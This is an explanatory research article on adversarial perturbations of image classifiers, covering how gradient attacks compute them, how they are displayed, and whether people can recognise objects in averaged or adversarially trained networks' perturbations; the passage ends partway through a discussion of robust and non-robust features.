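# Do recognisable patterns in adversarial perturbations help people inspect image classifiers?

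## What is an adversarial perturbation, and how is it turned into a picture?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "panda", "lemon" or "ambulance". Most are neural networks trained on large collections of labelled photographs. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that such a network will mislabel a photograph it had classified correctly if someone changes the photograph in a particular, hardly visible way. In one set of examples, they got a network to label every altered picture an ostrich. They called the altered photograph an adversarial example, and the change made to it is the adversarial perturbation.

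A perturbation has the same height, width and colour channels as the photograph, so it can be displayed as an image. It usually looks like coloured static, but under some conditions people can make out an object or part of one. They might then use the image to see what the classifier responds to and to look for its faults. How far that is reasonable depends partly on how the perturbation's values are calculated and how they are converted for display.

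### Scores, loss and gradient

A classifier receives a photograph as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values in total. Here, each value runs from 0 to 1. The network turns these values into one raw score per class, called a logit. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest probability.

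The loss is a single number that measures how badly the scores fit a given label. It is usually the cross-entropy loss, J(x, y) = −log p(y | x), where x is the image, y is the label and p(y | x) is the probability the network gives to that label. The loss is zero when this probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. The input gradient, ∇ₓJ, gives the rate at which the loss changes with each of the image's 150,528 values. Computing it takes a single backward pass through the network. One can also take the gradient of a class score instead of the loss.

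The gradient itself can also be displayed as a picture. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) describe the result as a noisy map that only roughly matches the regions a person would pick out. They leave open whether the scattered pixels are central to the network's decision or the noise is meaningless local variation in the gradient. To support the second explanation, they changed an image gradually, by so little in total that the first and last versions look the same. The network classified every version correctly, but the gradient at a single pixel still varied widely.

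### How an attack computes the perturbation

An untargeted attack seeks any wrong answer, so it raises the loss for the correct label. A targeted attack seeks one chosen wrong class, so it lowers the loss for that class. Either way, the attacker has to keep the change small, and two common measures of its size are L∞ and L2. The L∞ size is the largest change to any single value. The L2 size is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes, which permits a large change in a few places if the other values stay the same. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that no such distance perfectly measures what people find similar.

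Szegedy and colleagues looked for the perturbation r with the smallest L2 size that gave the image a chosen wrong label, while x + r stayed within the legal range of 0 to 1. That requires a slow search. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The sign function keeps only whether each entry of the gradient is positive or negative, so every value in the image moves up or down by exactly ε (unless its gradient is exactly zero). Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeat the step with a smaller stride α, recomputing the gradient each time:

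x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

Clip keeps each pixel value within ε of its value in the original photograph and within the allowed range. A targeted attack replaces y with the chosen class and subtracts the step instead of adding it. On the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, the one-step attack roughly halved a network's accuracy even at the smallest perturbation sizes tested. The iterated attacks fooled the network more often, with finer perturbations.

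Neither formula gives a unique perturbation for an image. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted an iterated attack from many random points near the same image, using handwritten digits and small photographs. The runs reached nearly the same loss but produced different perturbations, with angles between them close to 90 degrees. A displayed perturbation is therefore one of many that would have worked about equally well, and anyone who finds a shape in it should check whether the shape recurs in other runs.

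### Why something that looks like noise can work

Suppose a classifier computes one score, the weighted sum w·x of an image's pixel values, and labels the image "cat" when the score is above zero and "dog" when it is below. Adding a perturbation η to the image changes the score by w·η. Suppose also that each of the 150,528 weights is either 0.001 or −0.001, and that the perturbation changes each pixel value by 0.01, about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

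If every change has the same sign as its weight, the contributions all add up and the score moves by 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 1.5. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel. The sum of n random signs is typically about √n in size, so the score moves by about √150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.004. The two perturbations are the same size under either measure (0.01 in L∞, about 3.9 in L2), but the aligned one moves the score nearly 400 times as far. If the score is the logarithm of the odds, as in logistic regression, an aligned perturbation towards "dog" takes an image from 73% cat to 38% cat, while a random one leaves it at 73%.

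The two may also look alike. When the signs of the weights follow no arrangement that the eye can pick up, a perturbation made from them is as hard to read as the coin tosses. Nothing in the arithmetic requires this, however: had the weights traced the outline of a cat, the strongest perturbation would have shown a cat. (Adversarial training, which means training on perturbed images, changes what the gradients look like.)

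Real networks show the same gap between aligned and random signs. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested ResNet-50, a widely used network, on 200 ImageNet photographs. The network classified 83% of the unaltered photographs correctly, and 82% after every value was randomly raised or lowered by 0.02. When the changes were the same size but their signs came from an iterated attack on that network, it classified none correctly.

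The linear example is more an illustration than an account of what happens inside a deep network, which is not a weighted sum. Many networks are piecewise linear, and if the linear explanation were right, an image and its adversarial example should lie on the same linear piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports instead that they lie on different pieces, and that the network bends more along the sign-of-gradient direction than along a random one.

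In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) prove that a single gradient step is usually enough to change the answer of a two-class convolutional network with random weights. For a typical input x with d values, the step has an L2 size of order ‖x‖/√d, which is essentially the smallest possible. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, limits on their width and smooth activation functions. A network with random weights has learned nothing about any class, so the existence of an effective perturbation is not evidence that it depicts something.

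Goodfellow and colleagues had already found such a pattern hard to read in a very simple model, a logistic regression that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. For this model the one-step attack is exact, meaning that no other perturbation within the L∞ limit does more damage. At ε = 0.25 it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They printed the perturbation, which consists of the signs of the weights, and remarked that it is "not readily recognizable to a human observer" as having anything to do with 3s and 7s.

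### From numbers to a picture

You cannot display a perturbation directly, because many of its values are negative and the others are too close to zero to tell from black. Szegedy and colleagues multiplied theirs by ten, added 128 so that "no change" became middle grey on the 0–255 scale, and clipped values outside that range. This turns the changes of 0.01 in the linear example into greys of about 102 and 154, which are easy to see but have ten times the contrast that the network receives. Elsewhere in the same paper, they showed the magnified absolute value, which hides whether a pixel got lighter or darker.

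The attack formula partly determines what the picture looks like, so the same network, photograph and gradient can give two quite different pictures. A sign step raises or lowers each of a pixel's red, green and blue values by the same amount, so an unclipped perturbation can contain only eight colours and tends to look like confetti. A pixel that barely affects the loss appears as strongly as the one that affects it most. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) also describes a one-step attack that divides the gradient by its L2 length instead of taking signs, which preserves the relative sizes of the gradient's values.

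Smilkov and colleagues looked at similar choices for gradient maps and found that they can greatly change a viewer's impression. A few extreme values can leave the rest of the map almost black, so they suggest capping values at the 99th percentile. Multiplying the map by the photograph makes it look sharper, but an edge in the result may come from the photograph alone.

That last danger applies to perturbations too. To display untargeted perturbations, Menn and colleagues multiply them by −1 and then match their average and spread to those of ImageNet photographs. They flip the sign because these perturbations tend to work against the object in the photograph, like a faint negative of it. (They enlarge targeted perturbations and show them on top of the photograph, so the viewer can also see the photograph.) If the attack also clips its output to the legal range, as the iterated formula above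 does, a fully white pixel can only get darker, so after the flip it can only come out bright. For the same reason, a black pixel can only come out dark. The picture will therefore resemble the photograph whatever the network does. With a handwritten digit, where nearly every pixel is black or white, even clipped random noise would show the digit. Menn and colleagues noticed the effect on a picture of a lemon and left their perturbations unclipped.

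### Four claims about one picture

It is easy to mistake a picture of a perturbation for an explanation of the errors it causes. Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, attacked a chest X-ray classifier and saw its accuracy on 150 images fall from 89.3% to 62.0% at ε = 0.021. They enlarged the perturbation tenfold, saw structured noise concentrated in anatomically informative regions, and concluded that this explains the drop in accuracy. The accuracy figures show that the perturbation as a whole causes errors, but not that the part over those regions is responsible. Their dataset included outlines of the lungs and the infected areas, so they could have tested this by applying the perturbation separately inside and outside the outlines, but they did not. Also, if they used the sign formula printed in the paper, nearly every pixel changed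 by the same amount, so the apparent concentration must come from the arrangement of the signs, from clipping or from the display.

This section distinguishes four claims about a picture of a perturbation. The first is that the picture is recognisable, meaning that people can name its content more often than chance, which has to be tested on people. The second is that the recognisable content causes the classifier's errors, which can be tested by adding only that content to images and counting the errors. The third is that the picture is faithful, meaning that its visible content drives the inspected model's answer. The fourth is that the picture is useful, meaning that people do some inspection task better with it than without it.

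A perturbation can have one of these properties and lack another. The perturbation for 3s and 7s causes errors and exactly reproduces the signs of the model's weights, but nobody can read it. Clipped noise over a digit is readable but has nothing to do with the model. The difference between causing the error and being faithful is smaller but matters more in practice. People might see a cat's ear in a perturbation that changes the answer to "cat", when the network is responding to a fine texture inside the ear shape. A real ear pasted in the same place would then do nothing, and an inspector who concluded that the network relies on ears would be wrong. Even a faithful picture may be useless if it shows only that a dog classifier responds to dogs.

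*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) makes a similar distinction for language models, between plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. Its example is a text generator trained on human-written explanations, whose output will sound right but may not describe the model. Faithfulness is still difficult to measure. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers can assess it only through proxies that rest on different assumptions and may disagree. There is no obvious reason why faithfulness would be easier to measure for pictures.

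### What an inspector might want

Whether a pattern is useful depends on what the inspector wants to do. An inspector here is anyone who examines a classifier to learn what it relies on or where it fails. For example, an inspector who wants to predict errors on photographs the classifier has not yet received needs a pattern that gives information about more than the one photograph it works on.

An inspector may instead be looking for a spurious feature, a pattern that the classifier relies on although it is not part of the class, such as a watermark. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) have this aim in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*. They think ordinary perturbations are poorly suited to it, because these typically look like random or mildly textured noise and people learn little from them beyond the fact that the attack works. They want a guess that a person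 can put into words and then check on natural images, for instance that coloured circles push a picture of a bee towards "fly".

A third task is choosing between two models with similar test scores, which requires pictures that differ where the models differ. Perturbations from a single network are somewhat specific to that network. In the experiment by Menn and colleagues, perturbations computed from ResNet-50 reduced its accuracy to 0%, while three other networks still got between 58.5% and 67.5% right. Averaging over 270 networks made the content much easier to recognise, but the resulting perturbations reduced the accuracy of all four networks to between 10.5% and 16.5%. Such an average therefore mostly shows something the four networks have in common, which is little help to an inspector choosing between them.

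## What can people recognise in ordinary perturbations?

A perturbation computed from one network with ordinary training usually looks like static. Menn and colleagues argue that it still contains features people could name, such as a car's tyre or a cock's crest. People labelled the training photographs by what they could see, so a network that classifies well should rely at least partly on visible features, and a perturbation that fools it will probably alter those features. Menn and colleagues suggest that people don't see them in the perturbation because most attacks follow noisy gradients, and because each network has learned only some of the useful features, so its perturbation contains only fragments of an object. Averaging the perturbations of many networks should help with both problems.

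### Averaging over 270 networks

Menn and colleagues downloaded 274 ImageNet networks, kept four for testing and computed perturbations from the other 270. For a photograph x, the averaged perturbation is

V(x) = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ Vᵢ(x + Nᵢⱼ)

Here i indexes the m = 270 networks and j indexes the n = 10 copies of the photograph. Nᵢⱼ is the random noise added to each copy, and Vᵢ is the perturbation that the attack computes from network i. This gives 2,700 perturbations per photograph. The experiment covered 200 photographs, ten from each of 20 classes, and used three untargeted attacks: the iterated sign attack, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and DeepFool, which repeatedly approximates the network's class boundaries with straight ones.

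To see why this brings anything out, write the perturbation at one pixel as s + aᵢ + bᵢⱼ, where s is common to all networks, aᵢ is peculiar to network i, and bᵢⱼ changes with each noisy copy. If the last two are independent and average zero, the variance left after averaging is

σₐ²/m + σ_b²/(mn)

Averaging therefore shrinks the typical size of the network-specific part by a factor of √270 ≈ 16 and that of the copy-specific part by a factor of √2,700 ≈ 52, while s stays the same. A common pattern one tenth as strong as the network-specific part is practically impossible to spot in a single perturbation, but in the average it is about 1.6 times as strong as the remaining network-specific part.

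The noisy copies do not reduce aᵢ, which is the same in all ten. An earlier version of the study, *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and Lee, 2022), summed perturbations over 1,000 noisy copies on a single network and found faint checkerboard patterns. The patterns grew stronger and their spacing changed when the noise increased. They probably come from how the network's layers are built and have little to do with any class.

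The independence assumption is only roughly true because the 270 networks learned from the same collection of photographs. Averaging preserves any quirk they share, just as it preserves a recognisable shape such as a shark. Still, much seems to differ between networks. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) describes a similar pattern in models that use networks to predict brain responses. A one-step perturbation that strongly affected one ordinary model had little effect on the others.

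Averaging can also combine fragments from different networks' perturbations. If one network's perturbation alters the shark's fin and another's alters its tail, the average can show a whole shark that neither perturbation contained. Menn and colleagues count this as an advantage, and it is one for their question, but it is a drawback for anyone inspecting a single network. They also argue that averaging adds no new information, because the averaged perturbations still fool networks. That shows that the average keeps something effective, but not that it looks like what any one network contributed.

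### The object in negative

The patterns that emerge from the untargeted attacks mostly show the object in the photograph with the sign reversed. Menn and colleagues call this the masking effect. Adding such a pattern to the photograph lowers the contrast of the features that support the correct label, so that label's score falls.

The effect does not depend on gradients. Menn and colleagues also used the Square and One-pixel attacks, which search by trial and error, and again saw the object after averaging. These runs were slow (one averaged One-pixel picture took about 80 hours on a GPU), so they cover only 40 photographs for Square and 10 for One-pixel, and the evidence is the pictures themselves. Leaving out the added noise in the gradient attacks made the objects fainter but did not remove them.

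For the test with people, the researchers divided the 200 averaged perturbations from the iterated sign attack into four sets of 50. Twelve participants labelled each set, choosing from the 20 class names. After the researchers dropped the highest and lowest scorer in each set, the average accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 5% for guessing. Dropping these scorers cannot matter much, because the average over all twelve would be at least 74% even if every excluded low scorer had got nothing right.

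A more serious gap is that nobody showed people the single-network perturbations, or the averaged ones from the other two attacks. Menn and colleagues lacked the resources to do this, so they used classifiers in place of people: VGG-16 for ImageNet, four networks for CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes) and one for MNIST (handwritten digits). The scores below are the percentage of perturbations to which the classifier gave the original image's label.

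| Dataset and source of the perturbation | Iterated sign attack | Carlini and Wagner | DeepFool | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, single network | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| ImageNet, averaged | 56.0 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, single network | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10, averaged | 63 | 46 | 21 | 10 |
| MNIST, single network | 18 | 46 | 17 | 10 |
| MNIST, averaged | 57 | 44 | 68 | 10 |

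People probably cannot interpret a single ImageNet network's perturbation, but the evidence for this is only VGG-16's score of 5.5% and how the pictures look to the reader. People might score higher than 5.5%, because they did much better than VGG-16 on the averaged pictures (80.7% against 56%).

Using a classifier as the test can also overstate how recognisable a perturbation is. In the earlier version of the study, the averaged perturbations for CIFAR-10 cats had outlines that were hard to make out, yet the test networks labelled them "cat". The researchers then gave the same networks random noise. Three of the four labelled it "cat" between 77% and 100% of the time, and the fourth always labelled it "bird". For these networks, "cat" seems to be partly a default label for unclear images, which would count as successful recognition whenever the correct label was "cat".

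Perturbations from a single ordinary network usually look like static, but Menn and colleagues found recognisable shapes in those from a network trained on MNIST digits. With Carlini and Wagner's attack, averaging the perturbations over 100 such networks did not raise the score. How much people can recognise in a single network's perturbation therefore depends on the images and the attack as well as the training.

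People scored a point for naming the object in the original photograph, not the label that the fooled classifier would give. An inspector who has the photograph can already see that the object is a shark. The high score shows that the shark's shape survives averaging, which suggests that the networks respond to roughly the same places in the photograph. However, some of the shape could come from the photograph's own edges passing through the computation. The study did not run the same procedure on untrained networks, which would help separate this effect from what the networks have learned.

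### Does the visible part cause the errors?

Menn and colleagues tested whether the visible content causes the classification errors by splitting the averaged perturbations in two along human-drawn outlines of the objects in the ImageNet photographs. They set every value in the part they kept to plus or minus 0.02, according to its sign, then added that part to the photograph and tested the four held-out networks.

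The networks had an average accuracy of 81.8% on the unaltered photographs. The part of the perturbation inside the outline reduced this to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack, while the part outside reduced it only to between 60.6% and 69.0%. The inside part lowered accuracy more even though it covered only about 45% of the picture. In a version without noisy copies, as the size of the changes increased to 0.1, accuracy fell to 11.3% with the inside part but levelled off at 61% to 67% with the outside part.

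This is good evidence that a perturbation works better on the object than around it. It is less clear whether it works because of what people recognise, since the meaning of "human-identifiable features" changes during the paper. At first the phrase means a tyre or a crest, but in this experiment it means everything inside the object's outline, including any noise between the recognisable parts. Setting all values to the same size makes this worse, because the faintest noise inside the outline then counts as much as the crest. A network that responds mostly to the object would be affected more by any effective perturbation there, recognisable or not. Menn and colleagues could have checked this by dividing the single-network perturbations in the same way. If the part inside the outline also had most of the effect, even though people can't recognise anything in it, recognisability would not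 be the explanation.

The background part also lowered the networks' accuracy, by 13 to 21 percentage points. Random changes of the same size over the whole picture did not lower it on average.

The earlier version reports a more relevant test. The researchers set the weaker values of each averaged perturbation to zero, leaving mainly the parts that stand out to the eye, and the result still caused misclassifications. ResNet-50, for example, classified a wallet as a mailbag. They show only a few pictures and give no error rate, so it is hard to know how much of the attack's strength remained.

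Menn and colleagues also measured how far different attacks agree, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two perturbations that point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Inside the object's outline, perturbations that different attacks computed from the same single network had average similarities between 0.13 and 0.31. Averaging over the networks raised this to between 0.40 and 0.58, and adding the noisy copies raised it to between 0.43 and 0.64. These increases would be expected if averaging removes noise from a pattern that all the attacks share, but they don't show whether that pattern is the visible one. Even the single-network perturbations, which look like static, have quite a lot in common, since unrelated perturbations with this many values would typically have a similarity below 0.01. Menn and colleagues say that their findings do not rule out other causes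 of the errors.

### Features of the wrong class

Targeted attacks can add something new to a photograph. Menn and colleagues call this the generation effect. When they attacked a photograph of a Siamese cat with "tiger" as the target, the fur and blue eyes turned orange in the averaged result, and the stripes became more pronounced. In a photograph of a hen attacked with "cock" as the target, the hen got a larger, redder crest, brighter feathers and a green patch below the head.

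For an inspector this is the more interesting effect, because it concerns the class that the networks wrongly give. The evidence for it is also much thinner. There are a few example pictures and no test with people, and the viewer sees the enlarged perturbation on top of the photograph and knows what to look for. The researchers also chose pairs of similar classes on purpose. There are many ways to turn a car into a snake, they explain, and different networks find different ones, so that averaging tends to cancel the new features. The method thus works best where the networks agree on what is missing, as with the hen's crest. (Something similar can happen without a target. One averaged perturbation for a handwritten "1" contained a blurred "4", and another a clear "7".)

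Masking and generation describe what people see. *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (2019) draws a similar distinction using only the network's scores. Its procedure removes the perturbation from one grid cell of the adversarial image at a time. The perturbation in a cell counts as suppressing if removing it mainly restores the correct class's score, and as promoting if removing it mainly lowers the target class's score. In some cells it does both about equally.

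Whether suppression or promotion dominates depends on the pair of classes. In the paper's examples, suppression dominates when the attack changes the answer from rhinoceros beetle to ambulance, and promotion dominates when it changes howler monkey to paper towel. The two are balanced when catamaran changes to container ship, and the paper links such balance to an overlap between the regions that matter for the two classes. When the researchers confined a targeted attack to the region most important for the correct class, it needed a much larger change to succeed, so a targeted attack usually cannot rely on masking alone. Perturbations can be sorted this way without anyone looking at them, which makes the method useful for checking what somebody thinks they see. For example, if a patch of orange fur pushes the answer towards "tiger", removing it should lower the tiger score.

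### One network, many photographs

Averaging over networks keeps what the networks have in common. One can also stay with one network and combine many photographs. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, in *Attack to Explain Deep Representation*, looked for a single perturbation p that makes an ordinary network give a chosen label to almost any photograph:

maximise the average of P(target | x + p) over many photographs x, with ‖p‖₂ ≤ 10

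Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2021), in *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks*, an extended version of this work, explain that a perturbation computed for one photograph reflects that photograph's peculiarities and so reveals little about the classifier in general. Earlier researchers had computed "universal" perturbations, which fool a network on most images. These show regular patterns but no objects. Akhtar and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a target. If each image may end up in any wrong class, the computation does not steer the pattern towards a particular one.

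The procedure draws small batches from 256 random photographs, none of the target class in the main examples, and changes p step by step to raise the target's probability. One photograph, the seed, gets about half the weight in each step, and different seeds lead to different pictures of the same class. Once the average probability reaches 0.8, the procedure refines p. It passes p alone through the network's convolutional layers, finds the regions that produce the strongest activity, multiplies them by five and removes the rest. It then returns to the first stage, and repeats the refinement every 50 steps up to 300.

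The results for VGG-16 include shapes that a viewer can associate with nails and centipedes, and Jalwana and colleagues show similar patterns for three other ordinary networks. The perturbations here have an L2 limit of 10, which is not unusually large. Menn and colleagues' changes of 0.02 have an L2 size of about 7.8 on a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. The patterns in these ordinary networks count against the view that only robust classifiers, the kind that adversarial training produces, can give recognisable perturbations.

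Jalwana and colleagues did not test how recognisable the patterns are to people. The reader sees selected pictures with the class name next to them, and a centipede is much easier to find when you know to look for one. The researchers did test the perturbations from one network on other networks, and they take high confidence in the target label as a sign of shared features, but the CIFAR-10 cats show why that cannot replace a human viewer. The refinement step uses only the network, as the authors stress, but it selects what activates the deeper layers, which may not be what changes the network's answer. The position of the shapes also depends partly on the photographs. When the researchers covered the same area of every photograph with a plain patch, the centipedes appeared in or near that area.

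### Does more averaging show more?

If the noise argument is right, the content of a perturbation should become clearer as the number of networks grows. *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) varied that number from 1 to 64. It computed one targeted perturbation against the whole group of networks together, rather than averaging finished perturbations, and changed no value by more than 8/255, or about 0.03. The success rate on networks outside the group rose roughly with the logarithm of the group's size. The perturbations also looked increasingly like their targets (cat, car, ship, deer and bird).

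Liu and colleagues judged how recognisable the perturbations were by looking at examples, so there is no curve of human recognition to compare with the curve of attack success. Recognisability and attack success rise together, but this does not show that the visible content causes the success, because using more networks could improve each separately.

They also found a problem with plain averaging. When they used a common attack that averages gradients, the gradients of different networks increasingly cancelled as they added networks, until the attack stopped making progress. They suspect that the gradients of ordinary networks are mostly meaningless and point in random directions, and they switched to methods that favour directions on which the networks agree. This is compatible with the clear pictures that Menn and colleagues got by plain averaging. Menn and colleagues' clearest results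 come from untargeted attacks, where every network has the same object to mask, and they expected targeted features to cancel. They also increase the contrast of the result for display, so a common pattern can be clear to a viewer even if cancelling has left it too weak to guide an attack.

### How the answer options change the score

Psychologists have argued over a closely related question, whether people can tell what label a network gave to an adversarial image. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reports eight online experiments with about 1,800 people. Most participants had to guess which label "a machine" had given to each picture. Many of the pictures were "fooling" images, patterns made from scratch that a network confidently labels as an object such as a bagel or a pinwheel. Others were perturbed digits, photographs with a noisy patch in one corner,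 and objects with an altered surface. In every experiment, more than 80% of the participants agreed with the network more often than chance.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, object that this figure makes the agreement look stronger than it was. With 48 pictures and 48 possible labels, someone guessing would get one match on average, so a participant with two matches counted as agreeing with the network. They calculate that about 45% of participants would also count if they couldn't see the pictures. None of the 335 people in the two experiments of this kind agreed with the network on half or more of the pictures. The table gives the average agreement instead. The first five rows are from Zhou and Firestone's experiments, and the last two are from a new experiment by Dujmović and colleagues.

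| Pictures | Options | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 fooling images | Network's label and one random label | 74.2% | 50% |
| The same 48 | Network's first and second choices | 61.6% | 50% |
| The same 48 | All 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| 8 images like television static | Match one of the 8 to a given label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| 100 perturbed digits | The 9 other digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
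| 10 of the 48 fooling images | Network's label and three random labels | 49.8% | 25% |
| The same 10 | Network's label and three competing labels | 28.5% | 25% |

The last two rows differ only in the wrong answers offered. For example, one picture that the network labels "volcano" contains a bright orange curve. "Volcano" is a sensible choice when the other labels are random, but in the competing condition the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which could also have such a curve.

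A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose all you can see in a picture is something round and yellow, and five of the 48 labels fit, including the network's. How often you choose the network's label then depends on which other labels you are offered, even though you see the same thing each time. If the only alternative is a random label, it usually won't fit, and you will be right about 96% of the time. If all 48 labels are on offer, you have to guess among the five that fit and will be right 20% of the time. If the experimenter offers the network's label and three others that also fit, you can only guess and will be right 25% of the time.

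Zhou and Firestone had anticipated the problem, so they set the network's first choice against its second. Dujmović and colleagues reply that when a network is more than 99% confident in its first choice, its second need not be the most tempting alternative. Their own alternatives are open to the opposite complaint, because they picked them by eye to resemble the picture, and searching hard enough for lookalikes can lower any score. Zhou and Firestone also point out that the networks, too, only choose the best label from a fixed list, and that a picture can resemble a bagel without appearing to be one. That is a fair answer if the question is whether people and networks have anything in common, and the above-chance scores show that they do. It is less helpful to an inspector, who has no list containing the right answer and needs to know what the network picked out, not just which labels are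 compatible with it.

The results also depend on which images people see. Dujmović and colleagues had people pick the most and least convincing of five fooling images for each of ten classes. With random alternatives, other participants scored well above chance on the convincing images and below chance on the unconvincing ones, although the network was equally confident about both. They also made static-like images with a standard attack on two ordinary networks and asked people which of three images matched a given class. People performed at chance, and no image did significantly better. These images come closest to the static of an ordinary perturbation. Zhou and Firestone had doubted that people could see a gibbon in the tiny perturbation that makes a network label a panda a "gibbon", and suggested that the limits of eyesight and screens might be to blame. Those limits cannot explain the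 failure here, because the static was plainly visible.

Another of their experiments is relevant to averaging. It used 20 fooling images that each fooled at least nine of ten networks, with high confidence and mostly the same label. People again did well when the alternative labels were random, but they scored below chance when the alternatives were competing labels. So people can't necessarily read a pattern just because many networks give it the same label. This is a reason not to extend the 80.7% from masking, where the answer is the object in the photograph, to generation, where it is the wrong class.

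Perturbations may have a smaller effect on people even when they cannot name anything in them. Dujmović and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people saw perturbed photographs for about 70 milliseconds and became slightly more likely to choose the attack's target. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues report a similar influence in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). But a slight shift in people's choices does not mean they could say what the perturbation shows.

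The same reasoning about options applies to Menn and colleagues' list of 20 classes. It has four road and rail vehicles (ambulance, cab, trolleybus, bullet train), three roundish things (baseball, lemon, pizza), two pieces of crockery (cup, teapot) and two bear-like figures (giant panda, teddy). The other nine, including a shark, a snake and a broom, are not much like anything else on the list. Someone who could only tell which of these 13 kinds a picture belonged to, and guessed within the kind, would score 13/20, or 65%. People scored 80.7%, so they did see more than the rough kind of thing. But 65% is a better baseline than the 5% expected from guessing among all 20 classes, and the test cannot show whether people could have told the great white shark from ImageNet's other sharks. Asking people to name the content freely, or offering them close alternatives, would test whether they can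 make such distinctions.

Nobody seems to have published such a test, or any replication of Menn and colleagues' test with people, in 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent experiment is in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), where people classified images generated from ordinary and robust networks. They did relatively poorly on the ordinary network's images and significantly better on the robust network's. This fits the view that a single ordinary network gives people little to recognise, although the experiment used generated images rather than perturbations of photographs.

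## Why do perturbations look like objects after adversarial training?

A single network with ordinary training gives people little to recognise, but adversarial training can change that. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss small on the training photographs. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has changed every photograph:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(x + δ, y; θ) ]

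Here δ is the perturbation and ε is the limit on its size, in L∞ or L2. Each training step starts with a small batch of labelled photographs. The program first holds the weights fixed and runs an iterated untargeted attack on each photograph to approximate the inner maximum. It then computes the loss of the perturbed photographs for their original, correct labels and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The next batch needs new perturbations because the network has changed. With a seven-step attack, training takes roughly eight times as much computation as standard training.

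### Edges, and features of the wrong class

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) compared ordinary and robust networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced ImageNet with nine broad animal classes. The input gradients of the ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of the robust networks followed edges and other visible parts of the photograph, even though the researchers only rescaled them and clipped extreme values.

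An iterated attack then made large changes to the original photographs. With an ordinary network, the results looked like noisy versions of the originals, while with a robust network they took on features of another class and could often pass for pictures of that class.

The perturbations in the pictures were much larger than those in training. On the animal photographs, the L∞ limit was 0.005 during training (a little over one brightness step out of 255) and 0.25 for the pictures, fifty times as much. On CIFAR-10 the factor was eight. The pictures therefore show how the network responds to changes far larger than those it was trained to withstand. Tsipras and colleagues also relied on example pictures and did not test what people could name in them. Still, the patterns are good enough to be useful in practice. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses adversarial training on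 a classifier whose gradients steer an image generator towards a chosen class.

### Robust and non-robust features

Tsipras and colleagues suggest that people ignore small pixel changes, so a network that has learned to ignore them too will rely on more of what people rely on. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turn this into a claim about the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, adjusted to average zero. If the two classes are y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful when the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful when the average stays positive after an attacker has changed each image to make y·f(x) as low as possible. A useful feature is non-robust if its average does not stay positive under this attack.

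An example from Tsipras and colleagues, with numbers filled in, shows why a classifier would depend on such features. Suppose one input equals the label 95% of the time. Each of 10,000 other inputs is 0.04 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so it is almost useless on its own. But averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise to a standard deviation of 0.01, and the sign of the average gives the correct label more than 99.99% of the time. An attacker can reverse that sign by shifting each of these inputs by 0.08, which makes a classifier that uses the average almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the first input is right 95% of the time, but small changes to the inputs cannot change its answer. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, for a common type of linear classifier, ordinary training produces the accurate but fragile solution, while adversarial training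 produces one with 95% accuracy under attack.

To find out whether real photographs contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They gave each photograph a small perturbation that made an ordinary network assign it to a chosen class, then labelled it with that class. A person would see, for example, a slightly noisy photograph of a dog labelled "cat". The researchers then trained new networks on these pictures in the ordinary way and tested them on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

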